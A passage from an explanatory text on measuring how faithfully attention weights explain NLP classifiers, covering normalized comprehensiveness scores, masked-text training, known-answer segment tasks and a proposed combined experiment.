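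The same effect occurs in real models. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, erasing attention weights from largest to smallest flipped decisions much sooner, but erasing them in random order mostly did too. They interpret this as a sign of more brittle decision boundaries. Attention still ranked hidden states about as well as gradients did, or better, so brittleness was not the only change.

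Scores can even shift when the model stays the same and only the texts change. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on Yelp reviews and tested it on both Yelp and SST. The comprehensiveness of its attention was 0.14 on Yelp and 0.18 on SST, but for random words it rose from 0.12 to 0.17, so attention's lead over chance shrank. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on reviews of groceries, attention scored 0.22 and random words scored 0.27. They therefore recommend judging every explanation by how much its score differs from that of a random one.

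Carton and colleagues correct for a different problem, the prediction a model makes when it has no text. Suppose two models give a review's label a probability of 0.90. With an empty text, the first gives it 0.60 and the second 0.20. Removing all the text therefore lowers the probability by 0.30 in the first model and 0.70 in the second, so a comprehensiveness of 0.27 is 90% of the full drop in the first but only 39% in the second. Dividing comprehensiveness by the full drop makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't correct for brittleness.

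Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that two models can score differently even when both explanations are perfect. They use two linear models with four inputs:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

If every input is 1, both models output 1, and each coefficient is the true importance of its input. Removing the inputs one by one, most important first, and averaging the drops from the original output gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for f₁ and 0.90 for f₂. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs, which may be useful but doesn't make its explanation more faithful.

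Edin and colleagues searched for the best and worst possible orders in real transformers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Their remedy is to rescale each score:

(score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both linear models then score 1. Edin and colleagues say that 11 studies, including *IvRA* and *Enjoy the Salience*, compared such scores across models without rescaling. They suspect that decision flips have the same flaw but did not test this.

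### Texts with missing words

Text with deleted or masked words looks unlike ordinary training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests it by replacing each word with the mask symbol. The test score depends on the model's output for that symbol. No training example taught the model what to output there, so the output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values.

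They accept that the removal did change the model's prediction, but they object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data.

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts too. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but most of the words removed at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and many explanation scores also fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best of many random selections of words had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with ordinary training and 31.6 with the incomplete texts added. Models can therefore look easier to explain partly because they were not trained on texts with missing words.

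Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) developed this remedy further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on 16 datasets. They left half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they picked a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the words at random. This taught the model to handle texts with any share of their words masked.

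Performance on complete texts did not fall. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to learn two of the bAbI tasks. With every word masked, ordinary RoBERTa models did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the new models matched that guess. Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for texts masked by importance with those for randomly masked texts. Only the new models consistently showed no significant difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.

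They then masked words in order of importance, 10% at a time, without retraining the model, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random words. The table gives scores for the smaller RoBERTa on the same scale as before. A "signed" measure distinguishes words that support the label from words that count against it.

| | SST | bAbI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40 | 96 |
| Signed input-times-gradient | −12 | 66 |
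| Integrated gradients | 45 | 98 |
| Signed integrated gradients | 106 | 136 |
| Signed leave-one-out | 171 | 136 |
| Search for the best order | 187 | 139 |

Scores can exceed 100 because a signed measure can remove the words that support the right label and leave those that count against it, so the model does worse than it would with no words. The search looks for the order that scores best on this test, so its high score is unsurprising. Leave-one-out scored nearly as high, presumably because it also masks words and the model now handles masks properly.

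The nine measures did not include attention, so these results do not show whether RoBERTa's attention is faithful. The method also can't fix earlier experiments, since it applies only to models trained this way. But it avoids the main danger of training on a faithfulness test, because random masking does not reward the model for losing confidence when its most attended words are removed.

### Tasks with a known answer

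Another solution is to build a task in which the relevant part of the input is known. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) does this with inputs made of several segments. One segment, the foreground, determines the label. The others are background, drawn at random without regard to the label. The training data include the labels but not the position of the foreground.

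Their model scores each segment separately, turns the scores into attention weights, and classifies the weighted average. It has no encoder that could move information between segments. The measure of success is

FT = share of inputs in which the foreground gets the highest score

Pandey and colleagues found three ways for a model to be 100% accurate with an FT of only about 67–70%. They used nine segments per input, each a point in a plane:

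- **Elimination.** The model attends to the foreground for two of three labels. For the third, it attends to the background, and the classifier learns that an average without either of the other two kinds of foreground means the third label.
- **Two errors that cancel out.** The part that scores segments is too simple to separate foreground from background, but the classifier compensates for its mistakes.
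- **A powerful classifier.** The classifier learns to recognize the label from an almost equal average of all the segments before the attention has learned where to look.

The background contains no information about the label, so these models must be using the foreground, and a heat map that highlights the background is misleading. Deletion might not reveal this. In the elimination case, removing the foreground leaves an average that still looks like background, so the prediction would probably stay the same. Replacing the foreground with one for another label would change the prediction.

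Pandey and colleagues then made mosaics of nine small photographs. One photograph showed a car, plane or bird, which determined the label, and the other eight showed other kinds of things. They compared softmax with four alternatives: an added penalty on the entropy of the weights, sparsemax, spherical softmax and hard attention. Spherical softmax makes each weight proportional to the square of its score, and hard attention passes on only one photograph. The model averaged either the raw photographs or the output of its sixth layer. The table gives accuracy and FT in percent, averaged over three runs.

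| | Raw photographs | Sixth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0, 79.8 | 95.1, 86.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8, 80.0 | 95.4, 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8, 91.4 | 94.2, 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2, 91.1 | 95.1, 91.3 |
| Hard attention | 92.1, 87.6 | 74.5, 86.5 |

With raw photographs, sparsemax raised FT by almost 12 points without lowering accuracy. The entropy penalty also made the weights sparser, but attention didn't land on the right photograph any more often. Averaging at the sixth layer helped softmax but hurt sparsemax. On simulated points like those in the three examples, sparsemax had no advantage over softmax, while averaging at a later layer raised FT from about 77% to 87% for both. Sparsity can therefore help attention land on the right segment, but not reliably.

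Hard attention's result on the simulated points, an accuracy of 97% with an FT of 12%, is probably an error. If the classifier receives only one segment, and that segment is usually background, it can do little better than guess among the three labels. Its accuracy could then be at most 12% plus one third, or about 45%.

Artificial tasks also don't show how a model behaves on ordinary texts. Madsen, Meade and colleagues point out that a model tested by planting a known cue in real data may work differently on texts without the cue.

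### Imperfect tests can still rank explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so they suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A counterexample such as "awful plot" can't answer that question because it doesn't show how often real models swap their hidden states.

When Edin and colleagues rescaled comprehensiveness, the ranking of explanation methods within each model hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. The ranking of models changed more, with a correlation of only 0.25 on AG News. An ordinary deletion test can therefore be good enough to decide whether attention or gradients better explain one model. It is much weaker evidence that a repair made one model's attention more faithful than another's, which is what most of the studies of changed models claim.

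### A test that combines the remedies

A stronger experiment would combine these remedies:

1. Train the ordinary and the changed model several times each, with the same random masking of the training texts. Keep the faithfulness tests out of the training loss and the choice of settings.
2. Use ordinary texts and texts with a known answer, such as one sentence that determines the label among eight neutral ones. The encoder must process all nine together, so that it has the chance to mix information between them.
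3. For every trained model, mask words in order of attention, in random order, and in the best order that a search can find. Then calculate the share of the possible gain, as in the 19-word example.
4. On the texts with a known answer, check how often attention is highest in the right sentence. Replace that sentence as well as deleting it, to catch predictions by elimination.

If the changed model's prediction flips sooner but its share of the possible gain stays the same, the model has probably become more brittle. If attention moves to the right sentence but masking the highlighted words has no more effect than before, the heat map may have improved without explaining the prediction any better. A rise in both measures with similar accuracy would be much better evidence than any single test.

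The search is the slow part. With BERT, Edin and colleagues needed about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512 when the search kept five candidate orders at each step. For the models trained on AG News, it had to keep 1,000.
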